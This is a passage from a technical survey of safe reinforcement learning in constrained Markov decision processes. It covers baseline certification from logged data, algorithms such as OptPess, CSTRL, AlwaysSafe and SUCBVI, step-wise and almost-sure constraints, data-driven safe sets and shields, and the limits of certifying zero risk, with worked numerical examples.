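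A learner that doesn't know which action is safe can still keep the violation small. If it takes each action with probability 1/2 in the first episode, its expected cost is 0.5, which is 0.1 over budget. It can then tell from the observed cost which action has zero cost, so every later episode can be safe. An operator can therefore either supply the missing information in advance or accept some violation while the learner collects it.

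### Turning a log into a baseline

A log can supply the information without new episodes. The operator first uses one of the offline methods to certify a policy with an upper bound $\overline C\le\tau$ on its expected cost, which fails with probability at most $\delta_1$. The operator then runs an online algorithm with this policy as the baseline, $\overline C$ in place of $c_b$, and a failure probability of $\delta_2$. As before, the total failure probability is at most $\delta_1+\delta_2$. This holds even though the baseline depends on data, because the log is fixed before the first online episode and the online theorem applies to any fixed baseline.

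Using $\overline C$ instead of the true cost reduces the known margin. Suppose an episode has 30 steps, the budget is 12, and 2,000 logged episodes of the baseline have an average cost of 8. With $\delta_1=0.01$, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\overline C=8+30\sqrt{\frac{\ln 100}{2\cdot 2000}}\approx 9.02.$$

The margin falls from the observed 4 to 2.98. The time DOPE and DOPE+ spend on the baseline scales with the inverse square of the margin, so it grows by a factor of 1.8. For DOPE+ with ten states and four actions, it rises from about 675,000 episodes to 1.2 million, ignoring constants (own arithmetic). Liu and colleagues' bound for OptPess-LP has the smaller of $m$ and $m^2$ in the denominator. That is $m$ here, since both margins are above 1, so the bound grows by a factor of only 1.34.

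More data or a tighter bound recovers most of the loss. With 20,000 logged episodes, the factor of 1.8 falls to 1.18. If the standard deviation of the episode costs is 3, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 8.40 from the original 2,000 episodes, and the factor is 1.24. How the operator divides the failure probability matters much less. With a total failure probability of 0.02 and a million online episodes, allocating 0.005, 0.01 or 0.015 to the certificate changes the bound on OptPess-LP's baseline phase by less than 5% (own arithmetic).

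### Adding the logged counts to the online counts

The operator can also start the online algorithm with the log's counts instead of zeros, because the confidence intervals in Liu and colleagues' proof are valid regardless of which policy made the visits or when. The proof treats each state-action pair at each step as having a list of $K$ independent outcomes drawn in advance, with each visit revealing the next one. The intervals hold for every possible number of revealed outcomes at once. With $n$ logged episodes, each list needs $n$ more entries, so $K$ becomes $K+n$ inside the logarithm (own derivation).

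Four conditions have to hold:

- The log records the same states, actions and costs as the online learner will see. If the transitions change from step to step, it also records the step.
- The environment is the same.
- Whoever chose the actions had no extra information about what would happen next. If a worker took the fast route only after seeing that the aisle was clear, the log makes that route look safer than it is.
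- Nobody removed episodes because of how they ended.

If the certificate uses the same confidence intervals as the online guarantee, both rely on the same event, so one failure probability covers both stages. A certificate based on average episode costs relies on a separate event, so it needs its own share of the total failure probability.

In the example, the 2,000 logged episodes would replace only a small part of a baseline phase of about a million episodes. Certifying one policy takes far less data than narrowing the confidence set enough to try other policies.

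### When the environment has changed

A change in the environment since the log was collected can invalidate both the certificate and the counts. An operator who can bound the change can correct for it. Suppose that, for every state and action, the old and new next-state distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of next states. By the value difference lemma, the expected cost of any policy rises by at most

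$$\varepsilon\sum_{h=1}^{H-1}(H-h)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}.$$

With 30 steps this is $435\,\varepsilon$, so a margin of 2.98 covers only changes of up to about 0.007. Any changes in the costs themselves add to this total. The operator can correct the intervals based on counts by widening each one by $\varepsilon$ times the fraction of visits that come from the log, and this correction shrinks as new data arrive (own derivation).

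The log alone does not determine $\varepsilon$. Vignola and colleagues face the same problem when they start from a dataset or a simulator. They assume that a bound $B$ on the mismatch between the prior model and the real dynamics is known, and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, under every model the bound allows. Their algorithm tests policies on randomly sampled models because searching all the allowed models is intractable in continuous spaces. With one state dimension and $\delta=0.05$, raising $B$ from 3 to 5 raises the minimum number of samples in their formula from about 270 to about 800,000 (own arithmetic, omitting a term that would increase both numbers). They report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

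### A safe policy whose cost is unknown

Sometimes an engineer has good reason to trust a controller but no log from which to estimate its cost. Li and colleagues handle this case by running the controller first. Their main algorithm, CSTRL, mixes candidate policies with a known safe policy, as S-OPS does, so it needs a correct upper bound on the safe policy's cost.

For one budget, let $\bar Z_t$ be the average cost of the first $t$ episodes and

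$$a_t=H\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4K/\delta)}{2t}}$$

the allowance for sampling error. The learner stops running the controller alone as soon as $\tau-\bar Z_t\ge 3a_t$, and passes the bound $\bar Z_t+a_t$ to CSTRL. At that point the certified margin is at least $2a_t$, and it is always at least half of the true margin. The initial phase takes at most about $8H^2\ln(4K/\delta)/m^2$ episodes, where $m$ is the true margin, and every one of them is safe because the controller is.

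With $H=30$, a budget of 12, an average cost of 8, $K=10^6$ and $\delta=0.01$, the rule stops after about 5,000 episodes with an upper bound of 9.33 (own arithmetic). The fixed test above gave a tighter bound from 2,000 episodes because it checks the data only once, whereas this rule checks after every episode.

The learner still has to verify that the controller is safe. If the controller exceeds the budget, then with high probability the stopping condition never holds (own derivation). The rule is therefore unlikely to certify an unsafe controller, but it doesn't prevent violations while the operator waits.

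### Allowing violations in an estimation phase

Li and colleagues also consider a learner that knows neither a safe policy nor its cost, only that a strictly safe policy exists. It starts with an estimation phase in which it may break the budget. With several budgets, this phase is a game between two learning rules. One picks policies to minimise a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weights towards the budgets with the least slack. With a single budget there is nothing to weigh, so the phase works as follows:

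1. Run an algorithm that learns to minimise cost and ignores reward.
2. After each episode, add the budget minus the observed cost to a running total.
3. Stop when the total exceeds a threshold that grows as the square root of the number of episodes so far.
4. Build a baseline that picks one of the policies run so far at random, and estimate its margin conservatively.
5. Run CSTRL from this baseline.

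The phase ends because the cost-minimising algorithm improves. Compared with the cheapest policy, its total extra cost after $t$ episodes is at most of order $H^2S\sqrt{At}$. The cheapest policy has a margin of $\zeta$, so the running total is at least about $\zeta t-H^2S\sqrt{At}$. It passes a threshold of the same order as the second term after about

$$\frac{H^4S^2A}{\zeta^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. With $I$ budgets, Li and colleagues' bound has another term of order $IH^2/\zeta^2$.

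The resulting baseline still contains the unsafe policies from early in the phase, so the learner has to draw a policy again before every episode.

By the theorem, if the phase lasts $t_s$ episodes, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the hard violation is at most $Ht_s$ and every later policy is safe. Li and colleagues call the violation constant because this bound doesn't grow with the length of training.

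A constant violation bound can still be very large. With ten steps, ten states, four actions and a margin of 1, the estimation phase lasts about 4 million episodes before constants and logarithms, and the violation bound is 40 million units of cost. Li and colleagues define the margin as the smallest slack across the budgets under the best policy, measured in total cost per episode, so with one budget it is $\zeta$. Reading a margin of 1 as one unit per step, or ten per episode, would give 40,000 episodes instead of 4 million (own arithmetic). The theorem also assumes that training lasts longer than the estimation phase, so in this example it gives no guarantee for a run of one million episodes.

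The true violation should be smaller. With a single budget, a policy never exceeds the budget by more than its extra cost over the lowest-cost policy. The hard violation is therefore at most the total extra cost, which is of order $H^4S^2A/\zeta$, or 4 million in the example. An operator with one budget could also use a better algorithm in step 1, because the weights never change, whereas Li and colleagues need an algorithm that can handle changing weights. An algorithm whose extra cost matched the lower bound for ordinary reinforcement learning, $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAt}$, would end the phase after about $H^3SA/\zeta^2$ episodes, or 40,000 (own derivation).

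### OptPess-PrimalDual

Liu and colleagues' OptPess-PrimalDual doesn't require a known safe policy either. It requires only a cost $c_b<\tau$ that some policy is known to achieve. In the two-action example $c_b$ is 0, but this value doesn't identify the safe policy, so it doesn't make the first episode safe.

In every episode, the algorithm lowers the estimated costs and raises the estimated rewards to encourage exploration, instead of using a separate estimation phase. To be cautious, it uses a lower budget, $\tau-\epsilon_k$, where $\epsilon_k$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$. It applies this budget through a Lagrange multiplier, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program.

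The violation stays bounded because the budget reductions add up faster than the errors. Over $K$ episodes, the lowered estimates understate the true cost by at most about

$$8H^2\sqrt{S^3AK\ln(K/\delta')},\qquad \delta'=\frac{\delta}{16S^2AH},$$

and the multiplier contributes about $4H^2\sqrt K$. The reductions $\epsilon_k$ add up to about the first expression with 10 in place of 8 (own arithmetic), which is enough to cover both. What remains comes from the early episodes, when $\epsilon_k$ is so large that no policy may meet the lower budget. Their number is of order $H^4S^3A/(\tau-c_b)^2$, again leaving out logarithms.

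This bound covers only soft violation. Liu and colleagues say the algorithm breaks the constraint during its initial episodes, but the theorem doesn't rule out later violations. By contrast, every policy after Li and colleagues' estimation phase is safe.

The table uses the example above, with a budget of 5. It leaves out constants and logarithms, and the numbers are this report's own calculations.

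| Method | Episodes before the bound stops growing | Bound on total violation | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation phase, as Li and colleagues state it | 4 million | 40 million | Hard |
| Estimation phase, counting only extra cost (own derivation) | 4 million | 4 million | Hard |
| Estimation phase with the best possible cost minimiser (own derivation) | 40,000 | 40,000 | Hard |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | 40 million | 240 million | Soft |

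The published constants make the last row much worse. With $\delta=0.05$, $\epsilon_k$ doesn't fall to half the margin until about episode 170 billion. From the second episode on, the planner weights a unit of cost about 9,000 times as heavily as a unit of reward. The multiplier keeps rising for at least 1.5 billion episodes, because $\epsilon_k$ alone exceeds the budget (own arithmetic). In any realistic run, then, the algorithm would mostly minimise its optimistic estimate of cost and give little weight to reward. The violation would probably be far below the bound. An implementer can shrink $\epsilon_k$ to get useful behaviour, but the theorem then no longer applies.

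### Knowing only the dynamics that matter for safety

Often only part of the state affects cost. For example, a robot arm may overheat if its motor runs too often, regardless of where the arm is reaching. In *AlwaysSafe*, Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021) assume that an expert can write down an exact model of this part, while the learner must still learn the rest of the dynamics and the rewards.

The expert's model groups states. Two states may share a group only if each action has the same cost in both and the same probability of leading to each group. When variables describe the state, one valid grouping puts states together if they match on every variable that affects cost, directly or through other variables. The result is a smaller CMDP with known costs and transitions.

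Before each episode, AlwaysSafe solves a linear program over two linked occupancy measures. The detailed one uses the full state, optimistic rewards and a confidence set for the transitions. The abstract one uses the expert's model and must stay within the budget. The occupancy of each abstract state must equal the sum of the detailed occupancies in its group.

The program yields two policies. The abstract policy depends only on the group, so the expert's model gives its exact cost, and it is safe from the first episode. The detailed policy can achieve a higher reward but may be unsafe, because the planner also selects the most favorable transition model.

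One of the paper's examples shows both effects. The agent moves to room X with probability 0.9 and to room Y with probability 0.1. In both rooms, a risky action costs 1 and a harmless one costs 0. The reward is 1 for the risky action in room X and the harmless action in room Y, and 0 otherwise. With a budget of 0.1, the best policy takes the risky action in one out of nine visits to room X and never in room Y, and earns 0.20. The abstract policy must act the same way in both rooms, so it takes the risky action 10% of the time and earns 0.18. If the learner knows only that the probability of room X is between 0.8 and 1, the optimistic planner assumes 0.8 and takes the risky action in 12.5% of visits to room X, at a true cost of 0.1125, which is above the budget (own arithmetic).

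The simplest remedy is to run the detailed policy only if it meets the budget under every model in the confidence set, and the abstract policy otherwise. But the best policy usually uses the whole budget, so it fails this test even when the confidence set is very small. AlwaysSafe therefore has a version that lowers the planner's budget step by step until the detailed policy passes. If the program becomes infeasible first, it runs the abstract policy. In the example, the risky action's probability in room X would have to fall to 10%, which still earns 0.19 (own arithmetic).

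Simão and colleagues tested these versions in three environments, with 100 runs in each:

- In a three-state problem where cost depended only on the action, every safe version stayed within budget, but only the one that lowers the planner's budget reached the best reward. OptCMDP, which has no safety mechanism, exceeded the budget.
- In the two-room problem, the untested detailed policy was unsafe. The simple test never let the detailed policy run. With the planner's budget fixed at 90%, the test accepted it after about 500 episodes, but the reward stayed below the optimum. Lowering the budget step by step again reached the optimum safely.
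- In a grid with a cliff, the abstract policy was always within budget and also lost less reward than OptCMDP, which broke the budget for hundreds of episodes.

The cliff comparison gave AlwaysSafe an advantage over OptCMDP. Every state variable affected cost, so the "abstract" model given to AlwaysSafe was the full transition model. AlwaysSafe had to learn only the rewards, while OptCMDP had to learn everything. The plots also show averages over runs, and an average can stay within budget even when a single run exceeds it. The researchers narrowed the confidence intervals to cope with the cliff's large rewards, but the abstract policy's safety doesn't depend on those intervals.

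The main assumption is that the expert's model is exact. Simão and colleagues leave approximate models to future work. If the expert knows which variables matter but not the probabilities, logged data could supply confidence intervals for those probabilities. The expert's model has fewer state-action pairs than the full environment, so a certificate based on it should need less data (own suggestion).

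### Starting from related tasks

A robot maker may be able to simulate many warehouses before sending a robot to a new one. In *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, Ni and Kamgarpour (2026) use such simulations to start safely on the real task. They assume that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones, and they allow constraint violations only in simulation.

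During training, the algorithm collects enough tasks that nearly every new task is close to one of them. It learns a near-optimal candidate policy for each task, and one shared policy that is safe in all of them with a margin of at least $\xi$. In the real task, it starts with the shared policy and then mixes in the candidate with the highest predicted reward. If the observed reward or cost differs too much from the prediction, it drops that candidate and tries the next. Otherwise, it gradually increases the candidate's weight. With high probability, every policy it runs in the real task is safe.

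The central assumption is that one policy is safe in all tasks. The two-action example violates this assumption because no single policy is safe in every case, even though each case has a safe policy. It is therefore not enough for the operator to know that every task is feasible.

The theorem also requires a training task very close to the real one. With a discount factor of 0.9 (about ten steps) and $\xi=1$, the two must be within 0.00065 of each other in rewards, costs and probabilities. If the tasks differ in one parameter that ranges from 0 to 1, about 770 tasks cover the range, but two such parameters require about 590,000 (own arithmetic). The method needs less real-world data than safe learning from scratch only if the number of covering tasks is below about $S^2AH$, which is 4,000 with ten states, four actions and ten steps. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound, so for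 some task distributions no algorithm can do much better.

The method also needs a lot of simulation. The failure probability in the theorem is $26\delta$ plus $9\delta$ times the logarithm of the number of covering tasks. To keep the total at 0.05 in the one-parameter case, the algorithm would have to start by sampling about 160 million tasks (own arithmetic). Part of this failure probability accounts for an unusual draw from the task distribution, but none of it accounts for a warehouse that the distribution leaves out.

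### Pre-training on a log

*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi et al., 2025) introduces PLS, which combines offline training with cautious tuning in the real environment. PLS first trains a neural network to act so that its reward and cost match two targets given as inputs. The real cost often misses its target, so PLS then adjusts the two targets online, which takes far fewer episodes than learning a new policy. A Gaussian process predicts the real cost of each pair of targets, and PLS tries only pairs whose upper bound on cost is within budget.

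This procedure still needs a first pair of targets that is known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues consider the assumption mild, because an operator can choose low targets. But some policies they measured had a real cost above the target, so a low target alone doesn't guarantee safety. The operator could test the policy for the first pair on held-out data, as with any other candidate.

In nine simulated robot tasks with five runs each, PLS was the only one of seven methods to keep its average cost within the limit in every task. The untuned network exceeded the limit in two. These tasks have continuous states, and the safety proof assumes that the Gaussian process models the costs adequately. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur when it doesn't. They prove that the final targets are nearly the best available, but a better policy may exist that the pre-trained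 network can't produce with any targets.

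## Safety at every step instead of on average

Except in methods that start from a known safe region, the guarantees described so far limit only the expected cost of an episode, so a single episode can still cost far more than the budget $\tau$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that an episode costs at least $x$ is at most $\tau/x$. If an episode has ten steps and a maximum cost of 10, a budget of 0.2 therefore allows the maximum cost in up to 2% of episodes, or a cost of 1 in up to 20%.

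Low-cost steps can also offset high-cost ones within an episode. Suppose an operator wants a cost of about 0.3 per step and sets a budget of 3 for ten steps. A policy with two steps at a cost of 1 and eight at 0.1 stays within budget with a total of 2.8, even though two of its steps are well above 0.3. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, object to expected-cost constraints for this reason, since a robot has to avoid obstacles at every step. In their experiments, three algorithms for ordinary CMDPs settled on policies with a low expected violation, while their own algorithm reached the best reward available to policies that avoid unsafe states.

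### When expected cost equals the probability of failure

In one important case, a budget on expected cost does limit the chance of a bad episode. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 when it first enters an unsafe state, and the unsafe state is absorbing, so the agent stays there at no further cost. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if the agent fails and 0 otherwise, and

$$V_c^{\pi}=\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(\text{the agent enters an unsafe state}).$$

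A chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure to $p$, is therefore an ordinary budget of $\tau=p$. The delivery robot can collide only once per episode, so its budget of 0.2 limits the chance of a collision to one in five.

All the earlier methods apply to this case, and some of their bounds become tighter. The remaining cost never exceeds 1, so the transition allowance $2H\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h(s'\mid s,a)$ shrinks to $2\sum_{s'}\epsilon_h(s'\mid s,a)$ (own derivation). If the agent can fail repeatedly, the expected number of failures is at least the probability of failing at least once, so a budget on the expected number still implies the chance constraint but may be much stricter. The designer can avoid this by adding a flag to the state that records whether the agent has already failed, which at most doubles the number of states.

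*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) uses this equivalence for reach-avoid problems. The agent has to reach a goal, and the probability that it enters a forbidden state first may be at most $p$. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or a forbidden state. Each action has a penalty equal to its probability of leading directly to a forbidden state, so the expected sum of the penalties equals the probability of failure. The algorithm plans with a linear program and, with high confidence, keeps the failure probability within $p$ during learning.

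The analysis assumes that every policy finishes within a known maximum number of steps. Without that limit, even a small risk per step would add up. At 1% per step, the agent would have a 99% chance of failing within 460 steps (own arithmetic).

Mazumdar and colleagues also derive a formula for a safe baseline. It uses safe actions, which cannot lead directly into a forbidden state. The agent needs them only in the "proxy" states, which border the forbidden set. A designer who knows a safe action for every proxy state already has a policy that never fails (own derivation), so most of the difficulty is in finding those actions.

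The limit $p$ applies to the whole episode from its starting state. With $p=0.05$, a policy may reach a state from which failure is certain, as long as it does so in at most 5% of episodes.

### What a step-wise constraint limits

The delivery robot collides one time in five, so it meets a limit of 0.2 on the expected cost at step two. It would break that limit if the limit applied in every state the robot reaches, because its expected cost in a crowded aisle is 1.

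If the robot collides one time in five in either kind of aisle, it meets the limit in both states but still collides. Only an almost-sure constraint, which must hold with probability 1, rules out collisions.

In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), Castellano, Min and colleagues study almost-sure constraints. In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026), Zuo, Stradi and colleagues limit the mean cost of every state-action pair that the policy reaches. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues compute sets of states where an agent can remain with high probability.

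| Work | What it limits | Where the limit applies |
|---|---|---|
| Castellano and colleagues | Total damage, with probability 1 | Every trajectory that can occur |
| Xiong and colleagues | Mean cost of a state | Every state reached |
| Mazumdar and colleagues | Probability of failing before reaching the goal | The episode as a whole |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | Probability of leaving a set within $N$ steps | Every state in the set |
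| Zuo and colleagues | Mean cost of a state-action pair | Every pair reached |

None of these five uses the weaker step-wise constraint, which averages the expected cost at each step over all the states the agent might be in.

### Computing a safe set from data

To stay safe at every step, the agent must avoid unsafe states and any state from which every action might eventually lead to one. If the operator knows which transitions are possible, a simple recursion finds these states. An action is safe if its own cost is within the limit and all its possible next states are safe, and a state is safe if it has at least one safe action.

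With data instead of known transitions, the operator can replace "possible" with an upper bound on probability:

1. Start with every state that is not known to be unsafe, and with all their actions.
2. For each action, count how often it led out of the current set, and compute an upper bound on the probability that it does so.
3. Remove every action whose bound exceeds a chosen tolerance, then every state with no actions left.
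4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

In an invented example, a robot moves between a dock, a hall, a ramp and a ledge, and must not fall into a stairwell. The operator has data from 1,000 trials of each action and accepts a risk of at most 1% per step. The last three columns show how many trials ended outside the current set.

| State and action | Where the trials led | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
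|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock: wait | Dock 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dock: leave | Hall 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall: return | Dock 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hall: climb | Ramp 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Ramp: down | Hall 960, ledge 40 | 0 | 40 | Removed |
| Ramp: up | Ledge 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | Removed |
| Ledge: back | Ramp 985, stairwell 15 | 15 | Removed | Removed |
| Ledge: forward | Ledge 970, stairwell 30 | 30 | Removed | Removed |

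Round 1 removes the ledge from the set because both of its actions fail. Round 2 removes the ramp because both of its actions can lead to the ledge, even though no trial from the ramp ended in the stairwell. Round 3 removes climbing from the hall's actions but keeps returning to the dock. Round 4 changes nothing. The final set contains the dock, with both actions, and the hall, with one.

The data determine which set each bound refers to, so the bounds have to hold for every set that might arise. Four candidate states give 16 possible sets, and eight actions bring the number of bounds to 128. If the probability that any of them is wrong is kept to 0.05, an action with no exits in 1,000 trials has an upper bound of 0.78% on its exit probability. An action with one exit has a bound just above 1% and fails. With $S$ candidate states there are $2^S$ sets, so the number of trials needed per action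 grows roughly in proportion to $S$ (all figures are own calculations).

The operator can avoid this growth by using the first dataset to choose the set and a second, fresh dataset to test only the actions that remain. If three actions remain and each has another 1,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.41% per step (my calculation).

### Data-driven invariant sets

Hashimoto and colleagues use the same approach but test whole stretches of $N$ steps. For a candidate set $\Omega$, let $p_N(s)=1$ for every state $s$ in $\Omega$. For earlier steps, they work backwards with

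$$p_j(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'\in\Omega}P(s'\mid s,a)\,p_{j+1}(s'),$$

which is the highest probability of staying in $\Omega$ until step $N$. Since $P$ is unknown, they replace each sum with a lower confidence bound. They remove every state for which the resulting $p_0(s)$ is below $1-\varepsilon$ and repeat until the set stops shrinking.

This search produces only a candidate set, because the confidence bounds are valid only for a set chosen before seeing the data. The method therefore tests the candidate on an independent dataset. If the candidate passes, then with confidence $\eta$, from every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

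The theory covers linear MDPs with a known feature map. A tabular MDP is a special case with one feature for each state-action pair (own derivation), so the method applies there too.

The certified set can then act as a shield. A learning algorithm proposes an action, and the shield replaces any action that isn't on the state's list of safe actions. The operator has to supply a first safe set and its safe actions. The policy that collects the certification data can't depend on later shields, because the data would no longer be independent. The policy can use the first shield, which the operator fixes in advance (own derivation).

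The risk still accumulates over longer runs. If the shield allows a 1% chance of leaving the set at each step, the chance of leaving it within 30 steps can reach 26% (own arithmetic). Hashimoto and colleagues warn that, for $N$ above 1, freely combining permitted actions from step to step can break the $N$-step guarantee.

They tested the shield on a modified version of MountainCar, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They used two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 random seeds each.

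| Algorithm | Runs with no unsafe step | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| DQN without shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| DQN with shield | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| SARSA without shield | 9 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| SARSA with shield | 30 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The shield clearly helped, but the experiment provides little evidence about the size of any remaining risk. With 30 safe runs out of 30, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an unsafe run is still 9.5% (own arithmetic). The researchers also tuned the confidence term separately from the theoretical confidence level. The car's dynamics are deterministic, so the test included no rare transitions.

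### Why failure-free data cannot certify zero risk

No finite number of failure-free trials can show that an action is perfectly safe. If an action has had no failures in $n$ independent trials, the exact upper bound on its failure probability is $1-\delta^{1/n}$, or roughly $\ln(1/\delta)/n$. This bound falls as $n$ grows but stays above zero. With 300 trials and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 1%.

A better statistical method can't solve this. Suppose one action never fails and another fails on average once in 10,000 trials. The second action has a 97% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure, so the data usually look the same for both. However large $n$ is, a rule that declares an action perfectly safe after $n$ clean trials will almost always wrongly approve an action that fails rarely enough.

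The remaining risk can matter over a whole episode. If the agent takes $H$ steps and each has the largest failure probability that the data allow, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\big(\delta^{1/n}\big)^{H}=1-\delta^{H/n}.$$

After 300 failure-free trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of at least one failure in 30 independent steps is 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 8,900 failure-free trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about 90 million (own arithmetic).

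If the operator only needs to certify one policy, testing complete episodes is better. After 300 failure-free episodes of that policy, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure is about 1% for the whole episode instead of for each step.

### Assumptions that allow certainty

To certify a failure probability of exactly zero, the operator has to know something about which transitions are possible, and three kinds of knowledge are enough.

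The support of the transitions is the list of possible next states for each action. If the support and the unsafe states are known, the recursion finds the safe set without any data or transition probabilities. Zuo and colleagues report that Ming Shi, Yingbin Liang and Ness Shroff (2023) assume known supports and a known safe part of the transition graph, and require zero violations throughout learning.

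If transitions are deterministic, one trial of each action in each state reveals the only possible next state. With ten states and four actions, 40 trials are enough, provided the dynamics don't change from step to step. But the operator has to know in advance that the transitions are deterministic, because even 300 identical outcomes don't prove it.

A third possibility is a minimum probability $\rho$ for every transition that can happen. The chance of missing a particular transition in $n$ trials is then at most $(1-\rho)^n$. With ten states, four actions, $\rho=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 900 trials of each action reveal every possible transition with probability at least 0.95. In the example with the dock and the hall, if the minimum were 0.01, the 1,000 trials would have revealed every possible transition with probability at least 0.998 (own arithmetic). When every possible transition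 has been revealed, the chance of leaving the final set is zero.

The failure probability $\delta$ still applies when the conclusion is that the risk is zero. The result also depends heavily on $\rho$. If a transition has a probability of only 0.001, 1,000 trials miss it 37% of the time. It is harder to justify claiming that every possible accident has a probability of at least 0.01 per attempt than claiming that a transition is impossible, which can be justified by a fact such as a door being locked.

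### Finding unsafe actions with limited exposure

Castellano and colleagues use a minimum transition probability to learn which actions satisfy an almost-sure constraint. After each action, the agent observes a damage signal of 0 or 1, and no trajectory may contain any damage. The algorithm presumes at first that every state-action pair is safe, then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a pair at random from those it still presumes safe.
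2. Sample one transition from that pair.
3. Mark the pair as unsafe if damage occurred, or if every action in the next state is already marked.

It never marks a safe pair. On average, it finds all the unsafe ones after at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\ln(SA+1)$$

samples, where the lag $L$ is the longest time the agent may have to wait before an unsafe choice causes damage. For a guarantee with probability $1-\delta$, this number grows by a factor of $1+\ln(1/\delta)$. With ten states, four actions, $\rho=0.01$ and a lag of 2, the expected number is at most about 45,000, and the number for $\delta=0.05$ is about 180,000 (own arithmetic). The paper acknowledges that the bound is loose. The theorem states the minimum only for transitions, but a random damage signal needs one too. An action that causes damage once in a million trials takes about a million trials to expose (own derivation).

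Exposure, the number of times the agent samples an unsafe pair whether or not damage follows, has the same finite bound on average. The number of times damage occurs is much smaller. The algorithm marks a pair the first time it causes damage, so each pair can cause damage at most once, which gives a maximum of 40 times across all pairs in the example (own derivation).

The theorem also requires a generative model, which lets the learner sample any state-action pair directly. A robot in a warehouse usually can't jump from one state to another to sample the pair it wants.

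When a constraint allows up to $M$ units of damage per trajectory, adding the remaining allowance to the state reduces the task to the damage-free problem, with about $M+1$ times as many states.

In a simulated navigation task, the researchers first used two million episodes to learn which actions would lead to a collision. An agent that used this information then reached its goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training they checked. Ordinary Q-learning reached it in 49 of 100 runs, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison favours the first agent because the episode counts exclude the two million used for preparation.

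### Bounding violations during learning

Xiong and colleagues don't assume a minimum transition probability or free sampling. They allow violations during training and bound their total, which is the sum of the positive excesses over every state visited:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\{0,\;c(s_h^k)-\tau\}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a limit on the cost of one state, and costs depend only on the state. The only safety condition is that some policy avoids unsafe states from the starting state onwards.

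Before each episode, their algorithm SUCBVI lowers the cost estimates, treats the transitions it has seen as the only possible ones, and runs the recursion for the safe set. It then plans for reward within that set. With high probability, the set contains every safe action, but it may also contain unsafe ones. It is therefore an optimistic set for exploration, unlike the sets that Hashimoto and colleagues certify, and an operator shouldn't treat it as a safe region.

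With $T=HK$ steps in total, the violation is at most of order

$$\sqrt{ST}+S^2AH^2.$$

The first term comes from errors in the estimated costs. The second comes from transitions the agent hasn't seen before. There are at most $S^2AH$ of these, and each can cause violations for the rest of the episode. With ten states, four actions and ten steps, the second term is 40,000 and stays larger than the first for about 16 million episodes (own arithmetic, ignoring constants and logarithms). If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some gap, $S$ divided by the gap replaces $\sqrt{ST}$, and the violation grows only through logarithmic factors.

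Xiong and colleagues also prove that any algorithm with low regret on every problem has a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$ on some problem. Their abstract gives the regret of SUCBVI as $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, but their theorem gives $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$. The algorithm's reward bonuses add up to $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$ (own derivation).

Zuo and colleagues extend this approach to costs that depend on the action and the step as well as the state. Their algorithm, SVAE, has a violation of at most order $H\sqrt{SAK}+S^2AH^2$. The first term is $\sqrt{HA}$ times as large as in SUCBVI, or about 6 times in the example (own arithmetic), because the learner has to estimate more costs. With a minimum gap of $\Delta_c$, the first term becomes $SAH/\Delta_c$.

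This limit applies to the mean cost of a pair, so damage can still occur. If the cost is 1 for damage and 0 otherwise, a limit of 0.01 allows a 26% chance of damage within 30 independent steps (own arithmetic).

Their main result concerns regret. It is at most of order

$$\sqrt{SAHK\,\mathrm{Var}^*}+S\sqrt{AH^3\min\{K,\mathcal C\}}+S^2AH^2,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of total reward under any safe policy. Safety constraints can reduce this variance by removing actions with random outcomes. If it is zero, regret grows only through logarithms once $K$ exceeds $\mathcal C$.

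The quantity $\mathcal C$ measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. An action whose mean cost exceeds the limit by $g$ contributes $1/g^2$. If an action is unsafe only because it may lead to an unsafe state, it contributes that state's total divided by the probability of reaching it. Suppose an action leads, with probability 1/1,000, to a dead end where all four actions have mean costs 0.2 above the limit. The dead end contributes $4/0.2^2=100$, so the action contributes 100,000 (own arithmetic). Zuo and colleagues prove, for a family of tree-shaped problems, that any reliable rule needs at least on the order of this many trials to rule out such an action.

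SVAE uses the observed variance to shrink its reward bonuses, but not to judge whether an action is safe. An unsafe action's cost may not vary until the first rare accident, so a low observed variance would be misleading.

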